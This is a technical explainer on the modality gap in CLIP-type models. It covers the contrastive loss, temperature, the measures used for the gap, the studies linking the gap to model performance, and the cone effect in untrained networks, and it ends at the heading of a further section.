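# The modality gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP-type models

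## How CLIP-type models place images and text in one space

CLIP-type models are pairs of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program can compare. Both networks produce vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a brown dog" should have similar vectors. The right words are usually closer to an image's vector than the wrong ones, but the images as a group occupy one region of the space and the texts another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, where a "modality" is a kind of data, such as images, text or sound.

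CLIP-type models are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Most image classifiers of the time learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled pictures, and adding a category required more labelling. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained. They trained CLIP on the easier task of matching captions to images, which made training about four times more efficient again.

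### Two encoders and a sphere

Each of the two networks is an encoder, and the vector it outputs is an embedding. Radford and colleagues used two designs for the image encoder, the older convolutional ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into a grid of patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The text encoder is also a Transformer. Both encoders end with a matrix multiplication that gives their outputs the same number of dimensions, 512 in the widely used ViT-B/32. The encoders share no weights, and only the training objective connects them.

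The last step scales every embedding to length 1, which puts all images and all texts on the surface of one sphere. The usual measure of similarity there is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors of length 1 the cosine is simply their dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It also fixes the distance between the two points, since

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2(1 - x\cdot y).$$

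The points coincide when their cosine is 1, are at right angles and 1.41 apart when it is 0, and are at opposite poles, 2 apart, when it is −1. Distance shrinks as cosine rises, so ranking captions by highest cosine or by shortest distance gives the same order.

CLIP's cosines between images and captions are low. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used these cosines to grade machine-written captions. With ViT-B/32 they saw no negative values, and the cosines generally ran from about zero to about 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the scores over the range from 0 to 1. By the formula above, a caption with a cosine of 0.4 lies 1.10 away from its image, at an angle of 66 degrees. Although the cosines were low, they still ranked captions well, agreeing with human ratings on three collections of photo captions better than older metrics, which need human-written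 captions for comparison.

### The contrastive loss, one batch at a time

The model trains on batches of N image–text pairs. The encoders embed all 2N items, and the cosine similarities between every image embedding and every text embedding form an N × N table. The N matching pairs are on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had about a billion entries.

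An invented batch of three pairs is enough to follow the calculation:

| | "a brown dog" | "a red bicycle" | "boats in a harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Harbour photo | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The contrastive loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question: given this photo, which caption is its own? It divides the similarities in the row by a number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax, which raises e to each result and divides by the row's total, so that the row becomes a set of probabilities. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right caption. Each column poses the reverse question, from caption to photo. The loss is the average over all rows and columns:

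$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ that of its text. The literature also calls this softmax form InfoNCE.

At a temperature of 0.01, the dog photo's row gives "a brown dog" a probability of 0.993, for a penalty of 0.007. In the column for "a red bicycle", the dog photo scores 0.25, close to the bicycle photo's 0.28, so the bicycle photo gets a probability of 0.952. The penalty is 0.049, which is 86 per cent of the batch's total. The loss is the average penalty over the six questions, 0.009, which is already close to zero. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to reduce the loss, and in this batch nearly all of that adjustment goes toward separating the dog photo from the bicycle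 caption.

### What temperature does

The dog photo's two best captions score 0.30 and 0.25. At temperature 0.01, the softmax gives the first about 148 times the weight of the second ($e^{0.05/0.01} = e^5$). At 0.07 the ratio is about 2, and at 1 it is about 1.05. For the same three pairs, the loss at temperature 1 is 1.04, close to the 1.10 that blind guessing would give, even though every photo and caption is most similar to its partner. At this temperature, the loss can fall much further only if matching similarities rise far above the others, which requires moving the partners close together.

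Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how the repulsion spreads over the wrong answers. The push on each wrong answer is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where s is its similarity, so a low temperature concentrates the push on the closest rivals. As the temperature approaches zero the loss tends to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{match}},\, 0),$$

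with $s_{\text{max}}$ the similarity of the strongest wrong answer. This expression is zero as soon as the right answer wins, by however little. Wang and Liu also tried training on the limit itself, and the network learned nothing useful. Their experiments used images only, each pair being two altered copies of one picture, but the algebra is the same for images and captions.

CLIP comes fairly near this regime. Radford and colleagues trained the temperature along with the weights, starting from 0.07. They capped the multiplier on similarities at 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01, because training was unstable without the cap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that CLIP's temperature reached 0.01, the lowest value the cap allowed.

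The loss depends only on differences between similarities. Adding the same amount to every entry of the table multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels. For the loss to be small, the right caption must be more similar to the image than the wrong captions are, by several times the temperature, but the image and its caption can still be far apart. In the invented batch, the dog photo and its caption are 1.18 apart, and the loss is almost zero.

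Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, illustrate this with two small sets of points in a plane. Once each point's true partner is also its nearest neighbour in the other set, both the loss and its gradient (the signal training uses to adjust the points) can come arbitrarily close to zero while the two sets remain apart. They note that the global minimum is still perfect overlap of every pair. Many other arrangements have almost as low a loss, and training has little left to correct near any of them.

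### Alignment and uniformity

Two terms for describing such arrangements come from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Alignment is the closeness of matching pairs. Uniformity is how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, which Wang and Isola want because a spread-out set preserves more of the information in the data. Each has a formula, and in both a lower value is better:

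$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } x,y}\; e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

The first averages the distance between matched embeddings, raised to a chosen power α. The second averages, over random pairs of items, a quantity that shrinks as their embeddings get farther apart, and t sets how quickly it shrinks.

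Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss pursues both aims at once. With M wrong answers per question, and M growing without limit, the loss minus log M converges to the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

Only perfect alignment minimises the first term. An even spread over the sphere minimises the second, if an encoder can achieve it. For a finite dataset, no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and a perfectly even spread.

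Wang and Isola's theorem uses a single encoder f throughout, and in that setting it leaves no room for a modality gap, since perfectly aligned partners coincide. They had in mind two crops of one picture going through the same network, which cannot move its outputs away from themselves. In a CLIP-type model, the non-matching examples for an image are all texts, encoded by a separate network with its own weights. Mager and colleagues argue that the repulsive part of the loss can then fall trivially if all the images drift away from all the texts. This explanation is incomplete, because a drift that lowers every similarity equally also lowers those of the matching pairs, and the change cancels. The argument does show that a result about one encoder need not carry over to two.

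### Zero-shot classification and reading images through words

A trained model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the phrases and the picture, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Radford and colleagues reported that their best model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5 per cent for an earlier attempt. Its accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

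The wording of the phrases affects the result. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird), and single words are rare among the captions that CLIP learned from. Putting the name into the standard phrase raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 phrases added another 3.5. The model also did poorly at counting objects and classifying satellite photographs, and changing the phrases would not obviously fix this.

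Zero-shot classification compares one image with several texts, so it needs only the order of the similarities. The same comparison could also help show what a model has encoded about an image, which is hard to read from an embedding of 512 unnamed numbers. For networks trained on images alone, researchers have named the dimensions by matching them against hand-annotated datasets or by asking crowd workers. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) describes both methods. Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few learned directions. They find these directions automatically, but *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) notes that naming each one precisely remains a separate step.

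A CLIP-type model embeds words in the same space as images, so words seem to provide readable names for what the image embeddings represent. A text anchor is the embedding of a word or phrase, such as "harbour", that serves as a reference for describing an image embedding. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) embeds a large English vocabulary with CLIP and uses the results as anchors, naming each direction that a sparse autoencoder has found in the image embeddings after the closest word. The paper justifies this on the grounds that CLIP's training optimised the cosine between texts and images. This is true, but the training optimised the cosines only to rank captions against one another.

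Naming a feature after the words that activate it most can also give a slightly inaccurate name. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), which trains a variant of CLIP whose features can be named this way, reports that words and pictures match closely for most features. But its "British" feature responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it are mostly city names.

### The gap and the two questions it raises

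Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the first systematic description of the modality gap. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found the images and texts in completely separate regions. The average image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. They found the same kind of separation in models that pair text with video or medical images, in a model for amino-acid sequences, and even in untrained models with random weights.

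Liang and colleagues attributed the modality gap to the combination of the model's starting weights and the contrastive loss. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations that followed, including the loss alone, the temperature and mismatched pairs, too little training, and training data in which images and texts carry unequal information. In 2026, Chowers and colleagues found no clear explanation in the earlier work and proposed their own.

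The gap may also interfere with interpreting images through text. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, point out that training CLIP or SigLIP, a related model that uses a sigmoid form of the loss, does not require image and text embeddings as groups to occupy the same region. They also show algebraically how problems could arise. Each image embedding can be split into an offset shared by all images and a remainder specific to that image. Its similarity to a word is the sum of a contribution from each part, and the offset's contribution is the same for every image. A word whose embedding lies towards the images therefore has a higher baseline similarity to all of them, whatever they show. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which reconstructs image embeddings from a vocabulary of 15,000 words and short phrases, treats the gap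 as an obstacle to address before the reconstruction can work.

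## Measurements of the gap in released models

The distance of 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found between CLIP's average image and average text is the length of the gap vector, the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding:

$$\vec g=\frac1N\sum_i x_i-\frac1N\sum_i y_i$$

The gap is usually measured as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. An early measurement used 5,000 pairs from the validation set of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The distance is 0 if the two averages coincide, and 2 if all the images are at one pole of the sphere and all the texts are at the other. A single number can't describe how two sets of points are arranged in 512 dimensions. Researchers also use the angle between the averages, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses the modality, and a ratio called the Relative Modality Gap. These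 measures sometimes give different results for which of two models has the larger gap.

### What each measure leaves out

Multiplying out the squared length of the gap vector gives

$$\|\vec g\|^2=\overline{x\cdot x'}+\overline{y\cdot y'}-2\,\overline{x\cdot y}.$$

The bars stand for the average cosine between two images, between two texts, and between an image and a text, whether or not the image and text match. For CLIP the left side is 0.67, so the cosine between two items of the same kind is on average 0.34 higher than the cosine between an image and a text.

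The gap in this formula doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image, so shuffling all the captions would leave it at 0.82. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out this weakness in *Two Effects, One Trigger* and add that the length doesn't account for how much of the sphere a model uses. A gap of 0.82 is very wide for a model that places all its images in a small patch, but modest for one that spreads them over the whole sphere. A few extreme coordinates can also dominate the length.

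*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* defines the gap as the angle between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. A mean embedding has a length close to 1 if all the items point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 if they spread evenly over the sphere. The angle removes the effect of these lengths. If the two means are 0.82 apart, the angle is 54 degrees when both have length 0.9, and 72 degrees when both have length 0.7. But the angle is zero whenever the means share a direction, even if one set of embeddings is tightly clustered and the other is spread out, and it becomes mostly noise when both means are close to zero. It also doesn't depend on which image is paired with which text.

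A linear classifier fits a flat boundary to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy and complete separation gives 100. Chowers and colleagues describe the two modalities as linearly separable, which corresponds to 100 per cent. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap, since the classifier can do equally well with a narrow gap and a wide one. The test also requires embeddings that the classifier did not train on, because in 512 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 513 points, however they are labelled.

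Schrodi and colleagues designed the Relative Modality Gap (RMG) to take account of both the pairing and the spread:

$$\mathrm{RMG}=\frac{m}{w+m}$$

Here m is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and w is the average distance between two items of the same modality, taken over both modalities. Distance is half of one minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 to 1. The RMG is 0 when images and their captions coincide, 0.5 when an image is as far from its caption as from a random other image, and above 0.5 when the caption is farther away.

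The RMG has a limitation too, because a high value can mean separate regions, poor alignment or both. In one simulation, Schrodi and colleagues scattered 1,000 "images" and 1,000 "texts" at random over the same sphere and got an RMG of 0.499. The two sets occupied the same region, so there was no modality gap in the usual sense, and the high value came entirely from bad pairing.

### Why a UMAP plot is weak evidence

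Many people first see the gap in a plot made with UMAP, a program that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. Liang and colleagues used such plots to illustrate their findings. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and is designed to keep linked points close together. If an image's nearest neighbours are nearly all images, almost every link stays within one modality, and the plot shows two separate clusters. This can happen whether the gap is small or large, and the distance between the clusters has little meaning.

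Principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, provide better evidence. Projecting points onto a few of these directions can reduce the distances between them but not increase them, so groups that are separate in the projection are also separate in the full space. Chowers and colleagues projected CLIP's embeddings of the MSCOCO validation set onto the first three components and found the images and texts clearly separated.

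### Closer to a stranger than to a caption

*Decipher the Modality Gap* plots the cosines for CLIP ViT-B/32 on the same photographs and captions. Cosines within each modality are higher than those between images and captions, even for matching pairs. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured a length of 0.691 for CLIP's mean image embedding on a set of questions about MSCOCO photographs. The square of that length, about 0.48, is the average cosine between two images. Hessel and colleagues rarely observed cosines above 0.4 between images and captions with the same model. A photograph of a dog is thus typically closer to a photograph of a harbour than to the words "a brown dog".

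Zero-shot classification never compares image–image similarities with image–text ones, so the difference between them does it no harm. The difference would matter in a search over a mixed collection of images and text documents, where an image query would tend to return images first.

### A few coordinates carry most of the difference

Schrodi and colleagues compared the average image embedding with the average text embedding, one coordinate at a time. Most coordinates had similar averages in both modalities, but a few differed greatly. Plotting the embeddings on two of those few coordinates separated the images from the texts perfectly. They found this on both MSCOCO and ImageNet.

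Levi and Gilboa's *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports nine coordinates that act as "tags" for image or text. In coordinates 93, 134 and 494, the histogram of all embeddings has two peaks.

The gap's concentration in a few coordinates depends partly on the choice of axes. The contrastive loss uses only dot products, so rotating all the embeddings together would spread the gap over many coordinates without changing its length or any of the similarities. Schrodi and colleagues also found that each of these coordinates varies a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. This difference is harder to attribute to the choice of axes, and it complicates the idea that the gap is a simple shift. Setting these coordinates to zero also disturbs the rankings of captions.

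### How constant and how orthogonal the gap is

The simplest description of the gap is that the text embeddings are a copy of the image embeddings, shifted by one fixed vector. Under this description, every matching pair should differ by nearly the same vector, and that vector should be at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary within each set. Chowers and colleagues trace the observation about right angles to Zhang and colleagues' *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023), which covered models for several kinds of data.

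A short calculation tests the first claim. Write $\vec g_i = x_i - y_i$ for the difference within pair i. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_i\|\vec g_i\|^2=\|\vec g\|^2+\frac1N\sum_i\|\vec g_i-\vec g\|^2.$$

The average squared distance between matching image and text embeddings is the squared length of the gap shared by all pairs plus the scatter around it. For CLIP, the squared length of the shared gap is 0.67. If the cosine similarity of matching pairs averages at most 0.4, their squared distance averages at least 1.2. The shared gap then accounts for at most 56 per cent of that distance, and the rest varies from pair to pair. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate studies, but it suggests that CLIP's gap is only loosely constant across pairs.

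Schrodi and colleagues tested more directly whether the text embeddings are a shifted copy of the image embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of each class in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, and in three 100-class subsets of ImageNet. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once among the images and once among the texts, and measured the share of neighbour pairs that came in opposite orders in the two rankings. This share would be 0 for shifted copies and about 0.5 for unrelated rankings. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 on the other four sets, and SigLIP scored about 0.50 on all five. Taken at face value, the scores near 0.50 mean that you could predict almost nothing about which classes are close in the text embeddings from which are close in the image embeddings. This is surprising for models that classify such photographs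 well, and it needs independent confirmation.

Chowers and colleagues tested the second claim by measuring the angle between the gap vector and each embedding's deviation from the mean of its modality. The cosines were close to zero across several models and datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude.

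Chowers and colleagues also found that the gap vector is not fully orthogonal in practice. When they removed everything in it that lay along the principal components of the texts, the remaining vector could be much shorter than the original gap. "Nearly orthogonal" is still accurate if it means that the gap avoids the main directions of variation. The texts vary a great deal in some directions and very little in many others. A gap that lies in the low-variation directions has a small cosine with every individual embedding, but removing all the directions in which the texts vary at all also removes most of the gap. Chowers and colleagues therefore offer a version of their method that ignores directions with little variation.

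The coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues identified are a further difficulty. If the gap runs along coordinates in which one modality varies strongly, it can't be orthogonal to that modality's variation there. How serious this is depends on the size of the variation relative to the gap.

### Two off-centre ellipsoids

All these measurements use embeddings scaled to length 1. Levi and Gilboa instead studied CLIP's outputs before this scaling, which they argue flattens the original geometry and makes it hard to analyse.

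The image and text embeddings were each found to form an ellipsoid shell, a stretched hollow ball with few embeddings near the middle. Hollowness is common in high dimensions, where the points of a spread-out cloud tend to lie at similar distances from its centre. The shells are tilted because many coordinates rise and fall together. Both shells have centres that are far from the origin compared with the size of the shells.

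Because each shell lies well to one side of the origin, it covers only a limited range of directions, which is the narrow cone that other researchers describe. The image and text shells are in different places, so scaling the embeddings to unit length projects them onto two separate patches of the sphere.

CLIP's image and text embeddings sit in different places, but *Decipher the Modality Gap* found that they vary in some of the same directions. Levi and Gilboa's description of the modalities as living on separate subspaces can therefore mislead, because a subspace normally means a set of directions.

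### Gap and performance across 98 models

Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 released models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and several related models, to see whether better models have smaller gaps, as one might expect if the gap hurt performance. They started with 112 models and removed those fine-tuned for a particular task, earlier checkpoints of the same model, and those with an R@1 below 5 per cent on MSCOCO. They then compared each remaining model's gap with its R@1 for finding captions on MSCOCO and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

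Larger gaps were associated with slightly better performance or had no relation to it. Model size was more strongly associated with performance. Among models trained on more than 140 million pairs, Kendall's rank correlation (which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones) between size and performance was 0.58 on MSCOCO and 0.62 on ImageNet. Among models trained on less data, larger models tended to perform worse.

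Schrodi and colleagues name model size and embedding size as likely confounders, that is, factors that may affect both the gap and performance. The control that they report holds only the training dataset fixed. They compared models within each of five datasets, with these correlations between RMG and performance:

| Training dataset | Models | MSCOCO retrieval | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
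| DataComp-1B | 10 | 0.24 | 0.64* |
| LAION-400M | 7 | −0.62 | −0.71* |
| LAION-2B | 20 | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 12 | −0.14 | 0.30 |
| WebLI | 9 | −0.61* | −0.50 |

An asterisk marks p < 0.05. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, meaning that smaller gaps go with better performance, but only three of the ten are significant, and one of those three is positive. When the gap is measured by the length of the gap vector instead of the RMG, six correlations are negative, and the two significant ones have opposite signs.

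Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the DataComp-1B result on MSCOCO comes from a training recipe used for some of the models. The recipe trains larger encoders on shortened captions and on shrunken or masked images. In their view, it widens the gap, while performance improves for other reasons. When the models are split by recipe, the MSCOCO correlation becomes negative in both groups (−0.67 and −0.60), but neither value is significant.

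From this they conclude that the gap is "a problem worth fighting", but the evidence is too weak to support that. Models trained on the same data still differ in encoder size, embedding size and training recipe, any of which could change both the gap and the performance. Many of the models also share designs, so they are not independent examples. In addition, the numerator of the RMG is the distance between matching pairs. Good retrieval needs these pairs to be relatively close, so a negative correlation may reflect alignment alone. Testing whether the gap itself has any effect requires changing it while holding the rest of the model fixed.

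### Encoder size and training data

Training many models with the same recipe removes some of these confounders. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) did this in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on CC12M, a set of web images with captions, and kept the embedding size at 512. They then measured the length of the gap vector on 5,000 MSCOCO pairs.

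The paper's text reports that the gap shrinks roughly steadily as either encoder grows, except for a small rise when the two largest image encoders are paired with the largest text encoders. The plot's caption describes a U-shaped curve as the text encoder grows, more pronounced for larger image encoders. Both descriptions include a later rise for the largest image encoders, but they differ on how widespread and how marked it is.

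Zero-shot performance, by contrast, peaked at a moderate text encoder size for most image encoders, then declined as the text encoder grew. With an image encoder of 86 million parameters, average performance over 30 tasks fell from 38.2 per cent with a text encoder of 37 million parameters to 37.0 per cent with one of 145 million. Char and colleagues conclude that the gap may not be enough to explain zero-shot performance. A combination of alignment and image uniformity explained it better, accounting for 81 per cent of the variation between models in a cross-validated test on MSCOCO embeddings.

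Alignment got worse as the text encoder grew. Over much of the range, matching images and captions moved apart while the gap shrank, so the smaller gap was not a sign of better matching. The formula for the distance between partners shows how this can happen. As embeddings spread more evenly over the sphere, their averages move towards the centre and the gap vector gets shorter, but the scatter of individual pairs around that vector can grow by more than the gap shrinks.

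Training on more data does not seem to shrink the gap. Schrodi and colleagues measured models trained on CommonPool, a benchmark collection of web image–text pairs in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs at the small end to 12.8 billion at the large end. Without any filtering of the pairs, the results were:

| Pool size | Gap length, MSCOCO | Gap length, ImageNet | RMG, MSCOCO | RMG, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
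| Small | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| Medium | 0.773 | 0.837 | 0.537 | 0.595 |
| Large | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.603 | 0.651 |
| Extra large | 0.875 | 0.961 | 0.586 | 0.647 |

The two larger pools gave wider gaps than the two smaller ones on every measure. All the RMG values were above 0.5. For the large pool on MSCOCO, an image was on average about 1.5 times as far from its own caption as two items of the same modality were from each other. The gap on ImageNet was slightly larger for the extra-large pool than for the large pool when measured by length, but slightly smaller when measured by RMG.

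Every model in the table also has a wider gap on ImageNet than on MSCOCO. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and CLIP's value of 0.82 is for everyday photographs with ordinary captions.

### Medical images and medical models

Medical images are much more alike than everyday photographs. Restrepo and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP with two models trained on medical data, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, on four medical and four general datasets. They measured the length of the mean embedding in each modality, where a length near 1 means the embeddings lie in a very narrow cone. For CLIP's image embeddings, this length was 0.970 on chest X-rays and 0.986 on retinal photographs, compared with 0.654 to 0.862 on the general datasets. Squaring 0.970 gives an average cosine of 0.94 between two random chest X-rays, which leaves CLIP little room to tell them apart.

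Despite their different losses, CLIP and SigLIP had image cones of almost equal width, with values within 0.02 of each other on all eight datasets. SigLIP's text cones were wider than CLIP's on all eight.

Restrepo and colleagues report that cones are consistently narrower on medical data, but MedSigLIP is an exception. Its values for chest X-rays and retinal photographs, 0.731 to 0.770, fall within its range for general images. They also report that the two medical models have smaller gaps than CLIP and SigLIP on every dataset, including the general ones. They show this with projections onto principal components and give no gap lengths, so the size of the difference is unclear. They suggest that medical training widens the cones. This fits MedSigLIP, whose image cones are wider than SigLIP's on all eight datasets. It fits BioMedCLIP less well, because that model's image cones on the general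 datasets are about as narrow as CLIP's or narrower.

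## Experiments on starting weights

Liang and colleagues gave the first explanation of the modality gap, based on their finding that untrained models already have one. In their account, random starting weights confine each encoder's embeddings to a narrow cone, the two cones point in different directions, and the contrastive loss keeps them apart. Their experiments support the first two steps well, but the third is incomplete because training also produces a gap in models that start without one.

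### Cones in untrained networks

The cone effect is the tendency of one encoder's outputs to point in similar directions. To measure it, Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 MSCOCO images or captions with a single encoder and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Embeddings spread evenly over the sphere would average close to zero. They tested CLIP's image and text transformers and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They then gave the networks random weights, and finally replaced the images with random pixels and the text with random sequences of integers.

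| Average cosine between two inputs | Trained, real inputs | Random weights, real inputs | Random weights, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Image transformer | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Text transformer | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Even the least similar pairs in the trained networks had positive cosines, of 0.23, 0.05 and 0.01. Researchers had already seen cones in language models and had attributed them to training on text in which some words are far more common than others. But cones also formed in untrained networks given random integers that were all equally likely, so neither training nor uneven word frequencies are necessary. On real inputs, the untrained cones were narrower than the trained ones, which suggests that training widens cones that already exist.

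Liang and colleagues calculate that a cone with a typical cosine of 0.56 covers less than $1/2^{512}$ of the sphere in 512 dimensions. The cones are wider than this fraction suggests. A cosine of 0.56 is an angle of 56 degrees, and in 512 dimensions even a cone that reaches 60 degrees from its axis covers less than $10^{-30}$ of the sphere.

Liang and colleagues gave one architecture 25 different sets of random weights and fed the same MSCOCO data to each copy. Each copy's embeddings formed a distinct cone, visible in both UMAP plots and projections onto principal components. The result held for all three architectures and for noise inputs, and 11 ResNets trained on ImageNet from different random weights also kept separate cones. Because every copy received the same inputs, a gap between two encoders at the start doesn't require two kinds of data.

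The size of the starting gap is consistent with this explanation. If the two cones point in unrelated directions, the average cosine between an image and a text should be close to zero. The squared length of the gap vector is then roughly the sum of the untrained transformers' average cosines, 0.72 and 0.67, so the gap should be about 1.18. Liang and colleagues measured 1.189 in untrained CLIP models.

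Chowers and colleagues checked the starting arrangement again with 50 random initialisations of CLIP ViT-B/32, using 5,000 images and texts from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. They report that embeddings were much closer to the mean of their own modality than the two means were to each other. Liang and colleagues' cosines imply a smaller contrast, with a typical embedding about 0.55 from its own mean, a little under half the distance between the two means.

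### Why random layers produce cones

A neural network applies a nonlinearity between matrix multiplications. This is a function that acts on each number separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of this step by feeding random vectors to plain networks of 512 × 512 layers with random weights. As they added layers, the average cosine between outputs rose quickly if the network had a nonlinearity and stayed low if it didn't. With the sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, the average reached 0.99 after two layers.

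The reason is easiest to see with a ReLU. Suppose two inputs are perpendicular. A wide random layer turns them into two lists of unrelated positive and negative numbers. When the lists are multiplied entry by entry, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. The ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so none of the products are negative and the positive ones add up. If the layer has no bias (a constant added to each output), the cosine rises from 0 to about $1/\pi$, or 0.32.

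Liang and colleagues' first theorem covers a layer with a bias. Take two fixed vectors u and v, a random weight matrix W, a random bias vector b, and the ReLU function φ. The theorem states that

$$\cos\big(\phi(Wu+b),\,\phi(Wv+b)\big)>\cos(u,v)$$

with probability at least $1-O(1/d)$, where d is the number of outputs. The chance of failure therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d as the layer gets wider. The entries of W and b must be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The two vectors must also not be too closely aligned already:

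$$\cos(u,v)<\frac{2r}{1+r^2},$$

where r is the ratio of their lengths. For vectors of equal length the limit is 1, which rules out only identical directions. If one is twice as long as the other, the limit is 0.8. The condition is needed because adding the same bias to two nearly parallel vectors of different lengths can turn the shorter one more and widen the angle between them.

The proof shows that in a wide layer the new cosine is at least about

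$$\frac{1+u\cdot v}{\sqrt{(1+\|u\|^2)(1+\|v\|^2)}}.$$

For vectors of length 1 with cosine c, this equals $(1+c)/2$. Two perpendicular inputs would have a cosine of at least 0.5 after one layer, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three.

This guaranteed increase comes entirely from the bias, which adds the same vector to both outputs. A layer with a bias and no ReLU would give exactly the cosine in the formula. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why removing the nonlinearity nearly eliminated the cone effect in the experiment. The random inputs there had a squared length of about 512, so a bias with a squared length of about 1 hardly affected them. By the same formula, ten layers without a nonlinearity would raise the cosine from 0 to only about 0.02. Liang and colleagues write that their theory matches the experiments well, but the narrowing in their proof comes from the bias, while the narrowing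 in their experiment came mostly from the nonlinearity.

The second theorem concerns where the cone points. Let h be one coordinate of the network's output for a randomly chosen input, and let Θ stand for all its random weights and biases. The variance of h has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[h]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[h\mid\Theta]\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[h\mid\Theta]\big].$$

The variance in a layer's output comes partly from differences between inputs when the weights are fixed, and partly from differences in the average output between sets of random weights. Liang and colleagues prove that the second part makes up at least a share β of the total, where β is approximately the average cosine similarity between outputs of the previous layer. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1, ReLU layers, and normally distributed weights and biases with mean 0 and variance equal to 1 divided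 by the layer's width. If the previous layer's average cosine similarity is 0.99, at least about 99 per cent of the variance comes from the random weights rather than the choice of input.

Both theorems apply to plain layers with random weights. CLIP's transformers contain other operations, and training changes their weights, so the evidence for cones in CLIP comes from the measurements.

### Training from a corrected start

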